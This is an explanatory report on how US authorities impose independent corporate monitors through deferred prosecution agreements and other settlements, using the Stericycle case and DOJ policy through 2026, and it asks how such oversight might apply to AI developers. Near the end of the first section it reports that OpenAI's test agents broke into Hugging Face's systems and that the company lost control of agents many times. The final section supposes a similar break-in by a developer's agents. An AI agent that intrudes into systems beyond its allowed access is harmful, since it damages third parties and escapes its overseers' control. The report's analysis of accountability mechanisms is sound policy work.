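# Independent Corporate Monitors and Integrity Agreements as Imposed Safety Oversight for AI Companies

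## What an imposed monitor is

A corporate monitor is an outside person or firm that a government body or court requires a company to accept and pay for, in order to review the company's compliance and report on it. The arrangement, including the monitor's mandate, term, access, reports and fees, is called a monitorship. In the United States, a monitorship is usually part of a settlement. A company that has broken the law, or is alleged by an agency or state to have done so, promises to reform over a period of years and to let an outsider check that it does, either instead of being convicted or on top of paying a fine. Cases have ranged from false billing of public health programs to a fatal gas pipeline explosion.

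### From an employee's crime to a company's promise

The threat behind many of these settlements is criminal prosecution of the company itself, rather than its employees. Under early common law, a corporation could not commit a felony, though its members could. *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 overview of federal law by the Congressional Research Service, traces how courts began to hold companies criminally liable, first for failing to perform a legal duty and then for performing one badly. In 1909, the Supreme Court went much further in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. It saw no good reason why the law should not charge a company with the knowledge and purposes of its agents, so long as they acted within the authority the company had given them.

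Under the current federal rule, a company is liable for an offense if an employee or other agent committed it within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. This doctrine, called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), comes from accident law, where it makes a trucking firm pay for its driver's collision.

Neither condition is hard to meet. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the guidance federal prosecutors follow, collects the leading cases. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that the guilty employee, who worked for a subsidiary, had acted out of personal ambition. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction because he had acted partly for the company's benefit, since his advancement depended on its doing well and staying out of trouble with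 its regulator. A company can be liable even if it made no money from the crime. A policy against the conduct does not protect it either, since courts have held companies liable for acts they had expressly told their employees not to commit. Many states have a narrower rule, under which a company may be liable only for the misconduct of senior managers.

On the federal rule it is difficult to see how a company with tens of thousands of employees could avoid liability forever, however honest its management. The Department of Justice itself concedes that no compliance program can prevent all crime by employees. Much therefore turns on whether prosecutors choose to charge, and courts seldom review that choice. (An "agent" in this doctrine is a person or firm that acts for the company. AI agents are software, and a rule about what a human agent did and intended does not carry over to them in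 any obvious way.)

Prosecutors cannot jail a corporation, and convicting or even indicting one can hurt employees, investors, pensioners and customers who had no part in the crime. A conviction or indictment may also lead an agency to bar the company from government contracts or federal health programs. But if prosecutors drop a good case, a guilty company may face no consequences. The Department's middle course is a settlement in which the company stays in business, compensates victims and changes how it operates, while the government keeps the power to prosecute if the company materially breaches its promises.

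Such settlements take two main forms, deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs). In *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, a memorandum he sent to federal prosecutors as acting deputy attorney general, Morford (2008) complained that lawyers and judges used these names loosely, and distinguished the two by what the government files in court. In a DPA, the government files both formal charges and the agreement in court, then drops the charges after a set term if the company has kept its promises. In an NPA, the government files no charges and the two parties keep the agreement between themselves. Prosecutors have also used the term NPA for cases where, in return for promises, they dropped a charge they had already filed. In a plea agreement, the company is formally convicted, but the agreement can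 also include a monitor.

Agencies and states that cannot bring criminal charges, or prefer not to, can use a civil consent order instead. This is a binding order that a company accepts to settle the case, usually without admitting fault.

The Department sets several limits on the case for settling. Almost every conviction harms some innocent people, and prosecutors may not hold back for that reason alone. Harm to shareholders counts for less if they profited from widespread crime, even unknowingly. The Department considers a ban from government contracts a fitting consequence when top managers knew of the conduct and accepted it for years as a way of doing business. It also generally disfavors successive settlements with the same company. But prosecutors only have to weigh these factors, and the guidance gives outsiders no enforceable rights. A settlement that protects innocent people also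 spares the company, and the public gets something in exchange only if the company actually reforms, which prosecutors are poorly placed to check.

### Four features of a monitor

Four features distinguish an imposed monitor from other kinds of oversight. An outside authority imposes the monitor, the company pays for it, the monitor is independent of the company, and the assignment results from a past violation.

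A monitor can be imposed even when the company has formally agreed to it. The company signs its DPA, and often proposes the candidates for monitor, under threat of prosecution, and it cannot dismiss the monitor afterwards. Under Morford's principles, most agreements should let the government extend the monitorship if the company has not met its obligations. To end it early, the company has to show the government that circumstances have changed enough that a monitor is no longer needed.

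Because the company pays for the monitor, Justice Department policy now addresses the cost. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), a law firm's summary of rules issued that May, prosecutors must weigh the cost against the severity of the crime, the profits of the part of the company that committed it, and the company's present size and risk.

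A monitor is not an employee or agent of either the company or the government. The company may not use the monitor as its lawyer, and the government should obtain the company's promise not to hire the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ends. Independence also limits what a monitor can do. Because monitors do not answer to the shareholders, Morford left the design of the compliance program to the company, whose officers and directors remain responsible for running it lawfully. The monitor evaluates and recommends, with little power beyond that of the authority that reads the reports. If the company refuses a recommendation, the refusal and the company's reasons go to the government, which may consider them when deciding whether the company has honored the agreement.

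An imposed monitor is also tied to a past violation. Morford confined the monitor's responsibilities to what is necessary to reduce the risk that the company's misconduct will recur. The monitor's job is not to punish the company or investigate its history, though it will often include understanding what went wrong. In civil cases, "violation" has to include alleged violations, since a company that signs a consent order usually admits nothing. Even so, this feature limits the use of monitors more than the other three do, because no prosecutor, agency or court has an occasion to impose one on a company with dangerous plans but a clean record.

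Whether someone counts as a monitor depends on what they do rather than their title. Morford noted that some agreements call their monitors consultants or experts. *Statement of Principles for Selection of Corporate Monitors in Civil Settlements* (Delery, 2016), the corresponding Justice Department guidance for civil cases, applies the word to any third party whose job is to monitor compliance with a settlement, including one whose title is "trustee" or "auditor". A comparison with some neighboring roles shows how far the four features distinguish monitors from them.

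A financial auditor is similar to an imposed monitor. The law requires a listed company to have one, the company pays, and the auditor must be independent. But this applies to every listed company every year, whatever its record, and the auditor examines the accounts. A government inspector is also independent of the company and doesn't need its invitation, but works for the government and can visit without an earlier violation. A board safety committee is not independent, because its members are company directors who owe their duties to its shareholders.

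A court-appointed receiver is harder to distinguish from a monitor because all four features can be present. A judge appoints the receiver, the company's assets may cover the fees, the receiver is independent of the old management, and the case may have begun with a fraud. Morford excluded receivers from his guidance without explaining why. The reason is presumably that a receiver takes control of a business or its property and makes decisions about it, whereas a monitor reviews and reports while the managers continue to run the company. The four features therefore identify a monitor only when combined with the definition of the job, which is to review compliance and report on it.

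An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI developer with continuing access, so far by the developer's own choice. Such an evaluator may do much the same daily work as a monitor, but the developer can withdraw the access, and no one has to have broken the law first.

### The instruments that can carry one

To impose a monitor on a company, a government needs a settlement, an order or a criminal sentence that requires the company to accept one. US authorities impose most monitors through five types of legal instrument.

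| Instrument | Who imposes it | Legal basis | How long | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreement | Federal prosecutors, by agreement with the company | Prosecutors' discretion over whether to bring or pursue criminal charges | A negotiated term, which the government can usually extend or cut short | Prosecution for the original offense |
| Corporate integrity agreement (healthcare) | The inspector general of the US health department, by contract with the company | The power to exclude a company from payment by federal health programs | Usually five years | Stipulated penalties, meaning sums fixed in advance for each defined failure; at worst, exclusion |
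| Criminal probation | A federal judge, when sentencing a convicted company | Federal sentencing law | A term that the judge sets within a statutory limit | A return to court, where the judge can tighten the conditions or sentence the company again |
| Federal Trade Commission order | The Commission, usually with the company's consent | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | A term written into the order, often much longer than that of a criminal settlement | Civil penalties, which the government seeks in court |
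| State settlement | A state attorney general, often with a judge's approval | State law on consumer protection, unfair competition or public nuisance | A term written into the settlement | Enforcement in state court, including contempt where the settlement is a court order |

None of these brings a monitor automatically. In criminal cases, the Department tells prosecutors to decide on the facts, with no presumption for or against a monitor. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, the May 2025 policy, covers monitors under DPAs, NPAs and guilty pleas, and incorporates Morford's 2008 guidance. Elsewhere, the outside reviewer tends to have a different name and a narrower task. An independent review organization tests a company's claims or systems each year under a corporate integrity agreement, and an assessor reviews a company's privacy, security or AI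 program under a Federal Trade Commission order. Both reviewers have the four features, so they raise the same questions about independence and usefulness.

The instruments differ most in the judge's role and the strength of the threat. An NPA doesn't have to go before a judge, while a DPA is filed with a court. A judge sets the terms of probation, and the Department considers it appropriate for those terms to include building or reforming a compliance program. Prosecutors are supposed to include an agreed statement of facts in a DPA wherever possible, which strengthens the threat behind it. A company that breaches such an agreement faces prosecution after conceding much of what the government would otherwise have to prove. In healthcare, the inspector general holds the power of exclusion, and prosecutors negotiating a plea with a company that has defrauded the government may not agree to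 give up that power. A healthcare company can therefore end up signing separate agreements with prosecutors and the inspector general over the same conduct.

For AI, the question became practical in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the account of the state's complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That figure counts the company's own reports, and most of the incidents may not have been attacks on anyone. California has asked a judge to order changes in how the company works, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*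 (2026) reported in November. Florida had already asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. OpenAI answers that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and no court has yet ruled on California's claims. Both suits are civil, so neither state has to prove a crime. If either state obtains a binding order or a settlement, a judge or an attorney general will have to decide who checks that OpenAI complies.

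## How a deferred prosecution agreement installs a monitor

When federal prosecutors negotiate a DPA, they have to decide who will check that the company keeps its promises. They publish many of these agreements. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2022) with Stericycle, an Illinois medical waste company, is easy to follow from start to finish because the motion to end it is also public. Stericycle had taken part in a scheme to pay millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. The Fraud Section of the Department's Criminal Division handled the case.

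### The charge and the admissions

The process starts with a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged Stericycle in federal court in Miami with conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials and requires listed companies to keep accurate books. They filed the charge as a two-count information, which doesn't require a grand jury. Stericycle gave up its rights to an indictment and a speedy trial. It also agreed to a criminal penalty of $52.5 million, 25 percent below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range.

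Stericycle then signed a statement of facts, conceded that those facts proved the charges beyond a reasonable doubt, and promised not to dispute them if the prosecution went ahead. In return, the Fraud Section deferred the prosecution for three years, starting when the charges were filed or when Stericycle retained its monitor, whichever came later. The agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution.

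The main text of Stericycle's agreement covers the charge, the penalty and the consequences of breach, and a 14-page attachment sets out the monitor's powers and deadlines. The monitor had to assess whether Stericycle was complying with the agreement, and in particular whether its new anti-bribery program worked and how committed its directors and senior managers were to it. Prosecutors wanted a monitor because Stericycle had not yet fully implemented or tested the program.

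### Choosing the monitor

Stericycle had 20 business days after signing the agreement to propose three candidates, ranked by preference. Each candidate had to certify that they had no relationship with the company and had not worked for it in the previous two years. Stericycle promised not to hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for two years after the monitorship ended. The Fraud Section chose the monitor and could ask for new names if it thought a candidate unqualified. Both sides promised to use their best efforts to finish the selection within 60 calendar days of signing.

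The process took far longer for Stericycle, which signed on April 18, 2022, and retained its monitor on November 11, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Unopposed Motion to Dismiss Information* (2025). For those 207 days, no monitor checked whether Stericycle was keeping its promises. The delay also worked against the company, because the three years ran from November rather than April.

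Neither document explains the delay, but the number of officials who must approve a monitor probably adds to it. Under the Criminal Division's current rules, which Galeotti issued in May 2025, the company proposes three to five candidates and the prosecutors on the case interview each of them. The prosecutors then send a written recommendation to a standing committee for a vote. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the result but cannot choose or veto a candidate alone, and the office of the deputy attorney general makes the final decision. If a candidate is rejected at any stage, the prosecutors return to the remaining candidates or ask the company for more. Galeotti's target is 60 business days, or about 12 weeks. If a company seems unwilling to propose anyone acceptable and is delaying the monitorship, prosecutors may propose their own list.

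### The review cycle

Most of the other deadlines depend on the day the company retains the monitor. The table gives the latest day for each step in the Stericycle agreement, assuming everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor submits a work plan | 30 days from being retained | 30 |
| Company and prosecutors comment on the plan | 15 days from receiving it | 45 |
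| Monitor begins the first review | 60 days from being retained | 60 |
| Monitor issues the first report | 120 days from the start of the review | 180 |
| Company objects to recommendations, if it wishes | 30 days from receiving the report | 210 |
| Company carries out the other recommendations | 120 days from receiving the report | 300 |
| Monitor begins the second review | 120 days from the first report | 300 |
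| Monitor issues the second report | 120 days from the start of the review | 420 |
| Company carries out the second set of recommendations | 120 days from receiving the report | 540 |
| Monitor submits a certification report | 60 days from the end of that period | 600 |

The cycle fits inside a two-year monitorship with about four months left over, and prosecutors can approve short extensions. But the process is not fast, and Stericycle retained its monitor so late that the first report could have arrived 387 days after the company signed the agreement without anyone missing a deadline in the table.

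The work plan lists what the monitor intends to do and which documents the monitor wants to see. If the company and the monitor disagree about the plan, the Fraud Section decides. Galeotti's rules now require the monitor to submit a budget for the whole monitorship with the first plan, and prosecutors must approve an updated cost estimate before each review begins.

A monitor is expected to examine only part of a company. Stericycle's monitor was supposed to focus on the countries, business partners and dealings with officials that carried the most risk of bribery. The methods listed in the attachment are reading policies, watching selected controls at sample sites, interviewing people and testing the compliance program. The monitor could also rely on the company's own audits if confident of their quality.

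In *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors*, a feature in the Daily Journal, a former monitor named Ray recalled meeting everyone from the chairman of the board to the most junior sales staff. He toured plants on several continents with a team of up to four accountants and lawyers. He met "very little pushback", which he attributed to the threat of a criminal trial facing both companies he monitored. His account relies on memory and covers only those two assignments, and he may not know what the companies kept from him.

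Stericycle had to give its monitor access to "all information, documents, records, facilities, and employees" that the monitor reasonably requested and fell within the mandate. It only had to use its best efforts to provide access to former employees and outside suppliers.

Privileged documents, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to the company, are the main exception. The monitor is not the company's lawyer, so a company that hands over legal advice risks losing the right to keep it secret from others. If Stericycle wanted to withhold something because it was privileged, or because it reasonably believed that disclosure would break the law, it first had to try to resolve the matter to the monitor's satisfaction. If that failed, the monitor could require Stericycle to give the Fraud Section a general written description of what it was withholding and the legal basis for doing so. Prosecutors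 could then consider asking for the material themselves, but Stericycle could withhold privileged material from them too, provided it logged what it withheld and proved that each claim was valid. A company with a valid privilege claim can therefore keep a document from both the monitor and prosecutors.

The company can also resist recommendations. Stericycle had to adopt everything in the monitor's report within 120 days unless it objected within the first 30. It could object that a recommendation was unduly burdensome, unlawful, impractical, excessively expensive "or otherwise inadvisable", and the last ground covers almost anything. It then had to propose another way of achieving the same purpose and try in good faith to agree on it with the monitor, for 15 days after the first report or 30 days after the second. If they could not agree, Stericycle had to consult the Fraud Section. It did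 not have to carry out the disputed recommendation in the meantime, though prosecutors could later count the refusal against it.

If Stericycle's monitor found new signs of bribery, false records or weak accounting controls, it normally had to report them to the company's general counsel, chief compliance officer or audit committee, and could tell the Fraud Section at any time. If the monitor believed that misconduct had occurred, it had to tell the Fraud Section immediately, before telling the company. The attachment also recommends reporting directly to prosecutors, and not to the company, when the suspected misconduct involves senior managers or obstruction of justice, or endangers public health, safety or the environment. This clause covers only the kinds of misconduct the agreement addressed, so a danger unrelated to bribery or bookkeeping would not have triggered it.

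### Certification and dismissal

After the company has had 120 days to act on the second report, the monitor decides whether to certify that the compliance program is reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent violations, and that it is functioning effectively. The monitor must also assess in the certification report whether the improvements will last. The company separately certifies that it has adopted all the recommendations or the agreed alternatives. If the Fraud Section approves both documents, the monitorship ends. The Fraud Section can also end a monitorship without the monitor's certification if the company shows that doing so would be in the interests of justice.

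Stericycle's monitor certified its compliance program around May 20, 2024, a little over 18 months after being retained. The company was then due to report on itself until the agreement expired in November 2025, after which prosecutors would have six months to ask the court to dismiss the charge for good. They asked early, on April 21, 2025. The agreement allowed this if circumstances had changed enough and Stericycle had met its other obligations. Prosecutors cited Stericycle's cooperation, its improved compliance program and changes to its business that made bribery less likely.

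In another case, prosecutors asked a judge in August 2026 to release Freepoint Commodities, a trading firm accused of bribing Brazilian officials, from its deferred prosecution agreement nearly four months early (Steele, 2026, *Feds Seek Early End To Commodities Firm Bribery Case DPA*).

In June 2026, the Department of Justice announced a second DPA with Stericycle, for one year, over charges that the company had conspired to defraud the government by failing to report thefts and losses of controlled drugs. Some of the medicines in its care had ended up for sale on the street. The monitor cannot fairly be blamed for this, since the assignment covered bribery and bookkeeping, but the case shows that the public can learn little about the rest of a company from a certification.

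An earlier case is more troubling. In 2013, the defense company Raytheon settled with the State Department over breaches of arms-export rules and agreed to hire an independent special compliance officer to oversee a four-year decree. When the Department of Justice (2024) later settled a bribery case with Raytheon, it noted that the company had been engaging in the new misconduct during the same period. Raytheon had used bribes to win defense contracts from Qatar and had hidden the bribes from the State Department's export regulators, so the misconduct partly overlapped with the subject of the earlier decree.

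### Breach and extension

Stericycle would have breached its agreement by committing any federal felony, by giving prosecutors deliberately false or incomplete information, or by failing to cooperate, build the compliance program, or carry out any other obligation in full. A public statement that contradicted the statement of facts would also have been a breach, unless the company repudiated it within five business days of a warning from prosecutors. A company of any size will probably do something on this list within three years.

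The Fraud Section had sole discretion to decide whether Stericycle had breached the agreement, whether to blame the company for an employee's conduct, and whether to prosecute. It had to give the company written notice, and the company then had 30 days to explain itself. The agreement did not provide for an appeal to a judge.

If prosecutors had gone ahead, they could have used the statement of facts at trial, along with everything the company had told them and any leads they had found as a result. A breach also exposed Stericycle to prosecution for any federal crime the Fraud Section knew about, not just the original charges. The company had agreed to suspend the statute of limitations for the term of the agreement plus one year. A judge would still have decided the sentence.

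The threat of prosecution is awkward to carry out, because a prosecution would do the harm that the settlement was meant to avoid. Prosecutors have a milder option, which is to extend the agreement or the monitorship. The Fraud Section could lengthen the Stericycle agreement by up to a year in total if the company fell short. It could also keep the monitor for a third year if it was not satisfied after the second report. The monitor would then begin another review within 60 days. Prosecutors have used this option with the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson, which agreed to another year of its monitorship after a second breach of its DPA, according to Compliance Week's *All Deferred Prosecution Agreement articles*.

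### What a judge can do

A judge is involved in a DPA mainly because the Speedy Trial Act gives prosecutors 70 days to bring a case to trial once they file a charge. A three-year deferral is possible only if the judge agrees to exclude that time from the 70 days. If the judge in Miami had refused, the Stericycle agreement would have been void, but the company's admissions would have survived.

A trial judge tried to use this approval as a real check in the case of Fokker Services, a Dutch company. The company had voluntarily disclosed possible violations of US sanctions and export rules and negotiated an 18-month DPA with $21 million in fines. The judge refused to exclude the time, objecting that prosecutors had charged no individual officers and that the terms were too lenient, partly because they included no independent monitor, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Fokker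 Services* (2016).

The federal appeals court in Washington overturned his decision in April 2016. In *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, Srinivasan (2016) wrote for the court that the Constitution gives the executive branch the main say over whom to charge, with what, and whether to drop a charge, and that judges generally have no authority to second-guess those choices. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note on the ruling, *Courts Can Bark But Can't Bite* (2016), the judge may still ask whether the agreement really allows the company to demonstrate that it is obeying the law, and whether it is a pretext for evading the time limits of the Speedy Trial Act.

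On this reading, a judge cannot reject a DPA for lacking a monitor, even if the judge thinks the company needs one. The ruling binds only trial judges in Washington, so courts elsewhere could disagree, but its reasoning does not depend on anything specific to Washington. The reasoning also applies at the end of the process, when prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge.

A guilty plea gives the judge more control than a DPA does, because it leads to a conviction and the judge decides the sentence. The judge can reject the deal and may also take a direct part in choosing the monitor. The Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* (2023), written for its consumer protection lawyers, lets the government select a monitor under a plea agreement only if the court approves that arrangement. It also allows agreements in which the court appoints the monitor. Most companies sign a DPA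 to avoid a conviction, so they will resist a guilty plea hardest, even though it is the form of settlement with the most judicial scrutiny.

### Lighter versions

Many DPAs have no monitor, and the company reports on its own compliance. Scoular, an agricultural company, agreed to pay over $10 million after authorizing more than $400,000 in bribes to get its shipments past Mexican border inspectors. It will self-report for the three years of its DPA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces First FCPA Deferred Prosecution Of 2026*. Self-reporting is cheaper than a monitor, and the threat of prosecution still applies, but prosecutors mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them.

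A company can also hire an independent compliance consultant. In his memo, Galeotti tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's voluntary use of outside consultants, auditors or other experts has removed the need for a monitor. A consultant may be as skilled as a monitor and do much of the same testing. But the company chooses the consultant, sets the task and normally receives the report, so prosecutors have less reason to rely on the findings.

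The Stericycle agreement was a hybrid, with a two-year monitorship followed by self-reporting for the rest of the term. Stericycle had to send prosecutors at least two reports on its own program, at six-month intervals, and follow up on the measures the monitor had recommended. Raytheon's agreement provided for a monitor for the full three years. The hybrid saves money in the last year and lets prosecutors see whether the company keeps up its program after the monitor leaves, although they have to rely on the company's own account.

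The lighter versions may become more common. In March 2026, the Department issued its first corporate enforcement policy to cover every division. In *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026) read the policy as a signal that prosecutors should impose monitors only in limited circumstances.

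## When the Justice Department requires a monitor

Federal prosecutors had little written guidance on monitors until 2008, when a dispute over one appointment led the Department of Justice to issue some. Settlements had also become more common, rising from five deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) in 2003 to 34 in 2007, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

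### The Ashcroft appointment and the Morford memo

In September 2007, Christopher Christie, the US attorney for New Jersey, picked John Ashcroft to monitor Zimmer, a medical device maker accused of bribing surgeons. Ashcroft had been US attorney general and Christie's boss. Zimmer's parent company told investors that the monitor's fees and expenses would average between $1.55 million and $2.9 million a month, or $27.9 million to $52.2 million over 18 months.

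Members of Congress introduced a bill to regulate such agreements and called Ashcroft to a hearing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ashcroft No conflict over monitoring deal* (2008) reported that the subcommittee's chairwoman suggested he had received "a back-room, sweetheart deal". Ashcroft denied any conflict of interest and said that the monitorship had not cost taxpayers "one thin dime". Zimmer did pay the fees, but this left nobody with much reason to hold them down. Christie was not spending public money, and a company facing prosecution is in a weak position to negotiate with the person who will report on it.

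The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing, *Deferred Prosecution* (2008), on whether corporate settlements should be "without guidelines". The Department had released Morford's memo the day before. To prevent conflicts of interest, Morford required a Department committee to review monitor candidates and the deputy attorney general's office to approve the choice, and prosecutors still follow both steps. He also noted that accountants or technical experts might suit some assignments better than former government lawyers.

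Morford wrote less about when a company needs a monitor. Prosecutors had to weigh a monitor's potential benefits to the company and the public against its cost and its effect on operations. A company without an effective compliance program might need a monitor, while a company that had left the business in which the crime occurred might not. He did not limit fees, although he thought a well-defined assignment would help keep them in proportion to the misconduct. The Department modified the memo in 2010, according to a note on its archived copy, but prosecutors still use his cost-benefit test.

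### Ten factors and no presumption

In October 2018, Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, put the division's selection procedures in writing, including who sits on the committee that votes on candidates. He also doubled the time a company had to wait before hiring its former monitor, from Morford's one year to two. His successor's *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) describes these changes and later revisions.

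Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco set out the rule against any presumption for or against monitors in October 2021. Some prosecutors or defense lawyers had probably been assuming a presumption against monitors, since she would otherwise have had little need to rule one out.

Monaco expanded on this in the Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (September 2022), which gave the whole Department ten factors to consider. Several concern the company's compliance program and whether the company has tested it. Others concern the misconduct itself, such as whether senior managers approved or ignored it and whether compliance staff took part. Prosecutors also had to consider whether the company had reported itself, whether it had disciplined those responsible, and whether a regulator or another monitor was already overseeing it.

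Monaco promised not to impose a monitor on a company that had reported itself and cooperated, if it had implemented and tested an effective compliance program by the time it settled. She also said that any agreement that imposed a monitor should explain why the company needed one, and that every office that handled corporate crime had to have a public process for selecting monitors by the end of 2022.

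Polite added the ten factors to the Criminal Division's rules in March 2023. He told prosecutors to consider a monitor where a company's compliance program was untested, ineffective, short of resources or not fully implemented. He also lengthened the wait before a company could hire its former monitor to three years, and applied it to the monitor's firm and team. Early in the second Trump administration, *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears*, a post on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, reported that Polite's memo had disappeared from the Department's website without a replacement.

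### The 2025 test

The replacement came on May 12, 2025, when Galeotti issued two memos. In the broader one, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025), he told prosecutors to impose a monitor only when necessary, which he defined as when the company cannot be expected to build an effective compliance program or prevent a repeat of the misconduct without "such heavy-handed intervention". Prosecutors now have to explain why the company could not reform without a monitor, so the policy may have much the same effect as a presumption against monitors, though it is not formally one.

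In the second memo, on monitors specifically, Galeotti set out four factors that prosecutors must consider.

| Factor | Points toward a monitor | Points away from a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of another crime that significantly affects US interests | Serious or repeated misconduct, such as sanctions evasion, healthcare fraud or helping a drug cartel | The company's risks have fallen by the time it settles |
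| Other government oversight | The company has a history of committing crimes under its regulator's supervision | A regulator, in the US or abroad, can ensure that the company builds an effective program |
| Compliance program and culture when the company settles | The program does not fit the company's present risks | The company has new leaders, has disciplined those responsible or has hired outside experts |
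| Maturity of the company's controls | The controls are too new to have shown that they work | The company has tested its controls and can keep them up to date |

Monaco listed as separate factors whether senior managers approved the crime and whether compliance staff took part. Galeotti did not, but prosecutors can still consider both because he also refers them to the factors in the Department's general manual.

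Prosecutors then have to weigh the benefits of a monitor against the drawbacks, which include the fees and disruption to the company's lawful business. Galeotti tells them to count only benefits that the settlement would not achieve on its own. In every Criminal Division settlement, company leaders must personally certify at the end, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance program in place. Galeotti believes this gives them a powerful incentive to comply even without a monitor.

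Morgan Lewis considers the limits on fees and the required meetings among the memo's most notable changes. Every settlement with a monitor must now cap the monitor's hourly rates, although Galeotti did not specify a figure. The monitor's budget must estimate staff and hours, and the monitor cannot be paid more than the approved amount unless prosecutors agree in writing that the extra work is necessary. This addresses the problem that Zimmer's fees exposed. However, a monitor who finds something unexpected may have to request more money before investigating it, though the request goes to prosecutors rather than to the company.

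The company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet together at least twice a year, though prosecutors can still speak to each side separately. Galeotti presents the joint meetings partly as a protection against monitors who overreach. He tells prosecutors not to assume that a company is neglecting compliance just because it argues that a monitor's proposal is unnecessary. He also says that no one should automatically treat a monitor's appropriate requests as an intrusion.

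Galeotti also shortened the wait before a company can hire its former monitor, from three years back to two. His rules cover only the Criminal Division; the Antitrust Division has its own selection policy, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*, which Assefi issued in January 2025.

### Early endings and the 2026 policy

Galeotti also announced a review of every existing monitorship, to decide whether it was still necessary, and a review of the length of all existing agreements. The Criminal Division had already ended several agreements early. In deciding whether to end others, prosecutors could consider the time already served under the agreement, how much the company's risks had fallen, the maturity of its compliance program and whether it had reported its own misconduct. Galeotti limited new agreements with companies that cooperate and reform to three years, except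 in "exceedingly rare cases".

Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* lists three monitoring efforts that the Department ended early, at the commodities trader Glencore, the British bank NatWest and Stericycle. Guidepost sells monitoring services, so it has an interest in the subject. Its list also needs some care, because Stericycle's monitor had already finished and prosecutors cut short only the self-reporting that followed. Glencore's case is clearer. Law360 Pulse's *Compliance Group Of The Year*, a profile of Glencore's law firm, WilmerHale, credits the firm with obtaining "early termination" of Glencore's monitorship, but says only that it helped NatWest's trading arm "end" its own.

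The Department also released Albemarle, a chemical company, from its NPA early and was reportedly considering an early end to the monitorship of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lawyers at Sidley Austin persuaded the Department to drop the monitor requirement in another settlement, involving the Navy and Coast Guard, according to Law360 Pulse's *Compliance Group Of The Year* profile of the firm. Prosecutors' request in August 2026 to release Freepoint early suggests that they were still shortening agreements more than a year after the review began.

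Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) reported that some monitorships survived the policy's first six months. Raytheon's, for example, would run into 2027 under its original terms, though prosecutors may have since ended it early. It is unclear how many remain, or whether the Criminal Division has imposed any new ones under Galeotti's test.

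On March 10, 2026, the Department extended a version of the Criminal Division's approach to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The new policy has three parts, as the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* explains:

- **Part I:** Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reported its misconduct, fully cooperated and put things right, if there are no aggravating circumstances.
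- **Part II:** A company that cooperated and put things right but does not qualify for Part I will normally get an NPA of less than three years and no monitor. Its fine will be 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range. The exception is for "particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances".
- **Part III:** In all other cases, prosecutors decide what form the settlement takes and what it requires.

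U.S. attorneys' offices now have less room to set their own policies. The Department's new policy appears to override a program that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had published two weeks earlier, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Monaco had promised to spare companies a monitor only if their compliance programs had been tested, but the Department's summary of the new policy does not mention testing.

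### The factors applied to an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's agents break into another company's systems during a security test. A manager sees the alerts but lets the test run for two more days because the results will help the next product. After the victim makes the attack public, the developer reports its part to prosecutors, cooperates with them, restricts its testing, disciplines the manager and hires an outside security firm. Its new controls are four months old when settlement talks begin, and no federal agency supervises its testing.

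The example includes the manager because a criminal settlement requires a crime. In this example, prosecutors can prove one based on what the manager knew and did, which under the federal rule would make the company liable too. If no employee had known about the attack, prosecutors might have no criminal case, and so no settlement that could include a monitor.

The risk of recurrence supports imposing a monitor. Stericycle had made bribery less likely by changing its business, but the developer will keep testing agents, and its next model will probably be more capable. It is less clear whether another break-in would significantly affect US interests. Galeotti's examples are mostly fraud, bribery, sanctions evasion and help for cartels or terrorists. They don't include computer intrusion, but his list is open-ended and includes offenses detrimental to national security. A break-in would probably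 qualify if thousands of other companies used the victim's software, but might not if the victim were a small firm that repaired the damage in a day.

The lack of a federal regulator also favors appointing a monitor, since no agency could ensure that the developer builds an effective compliance program. The developer might point to a foreign regulator, which Galeotti allows prosecutors to consider. Prosecutors would consider an embedded evaluator as part of the developer's compliance program, not as government oversight.

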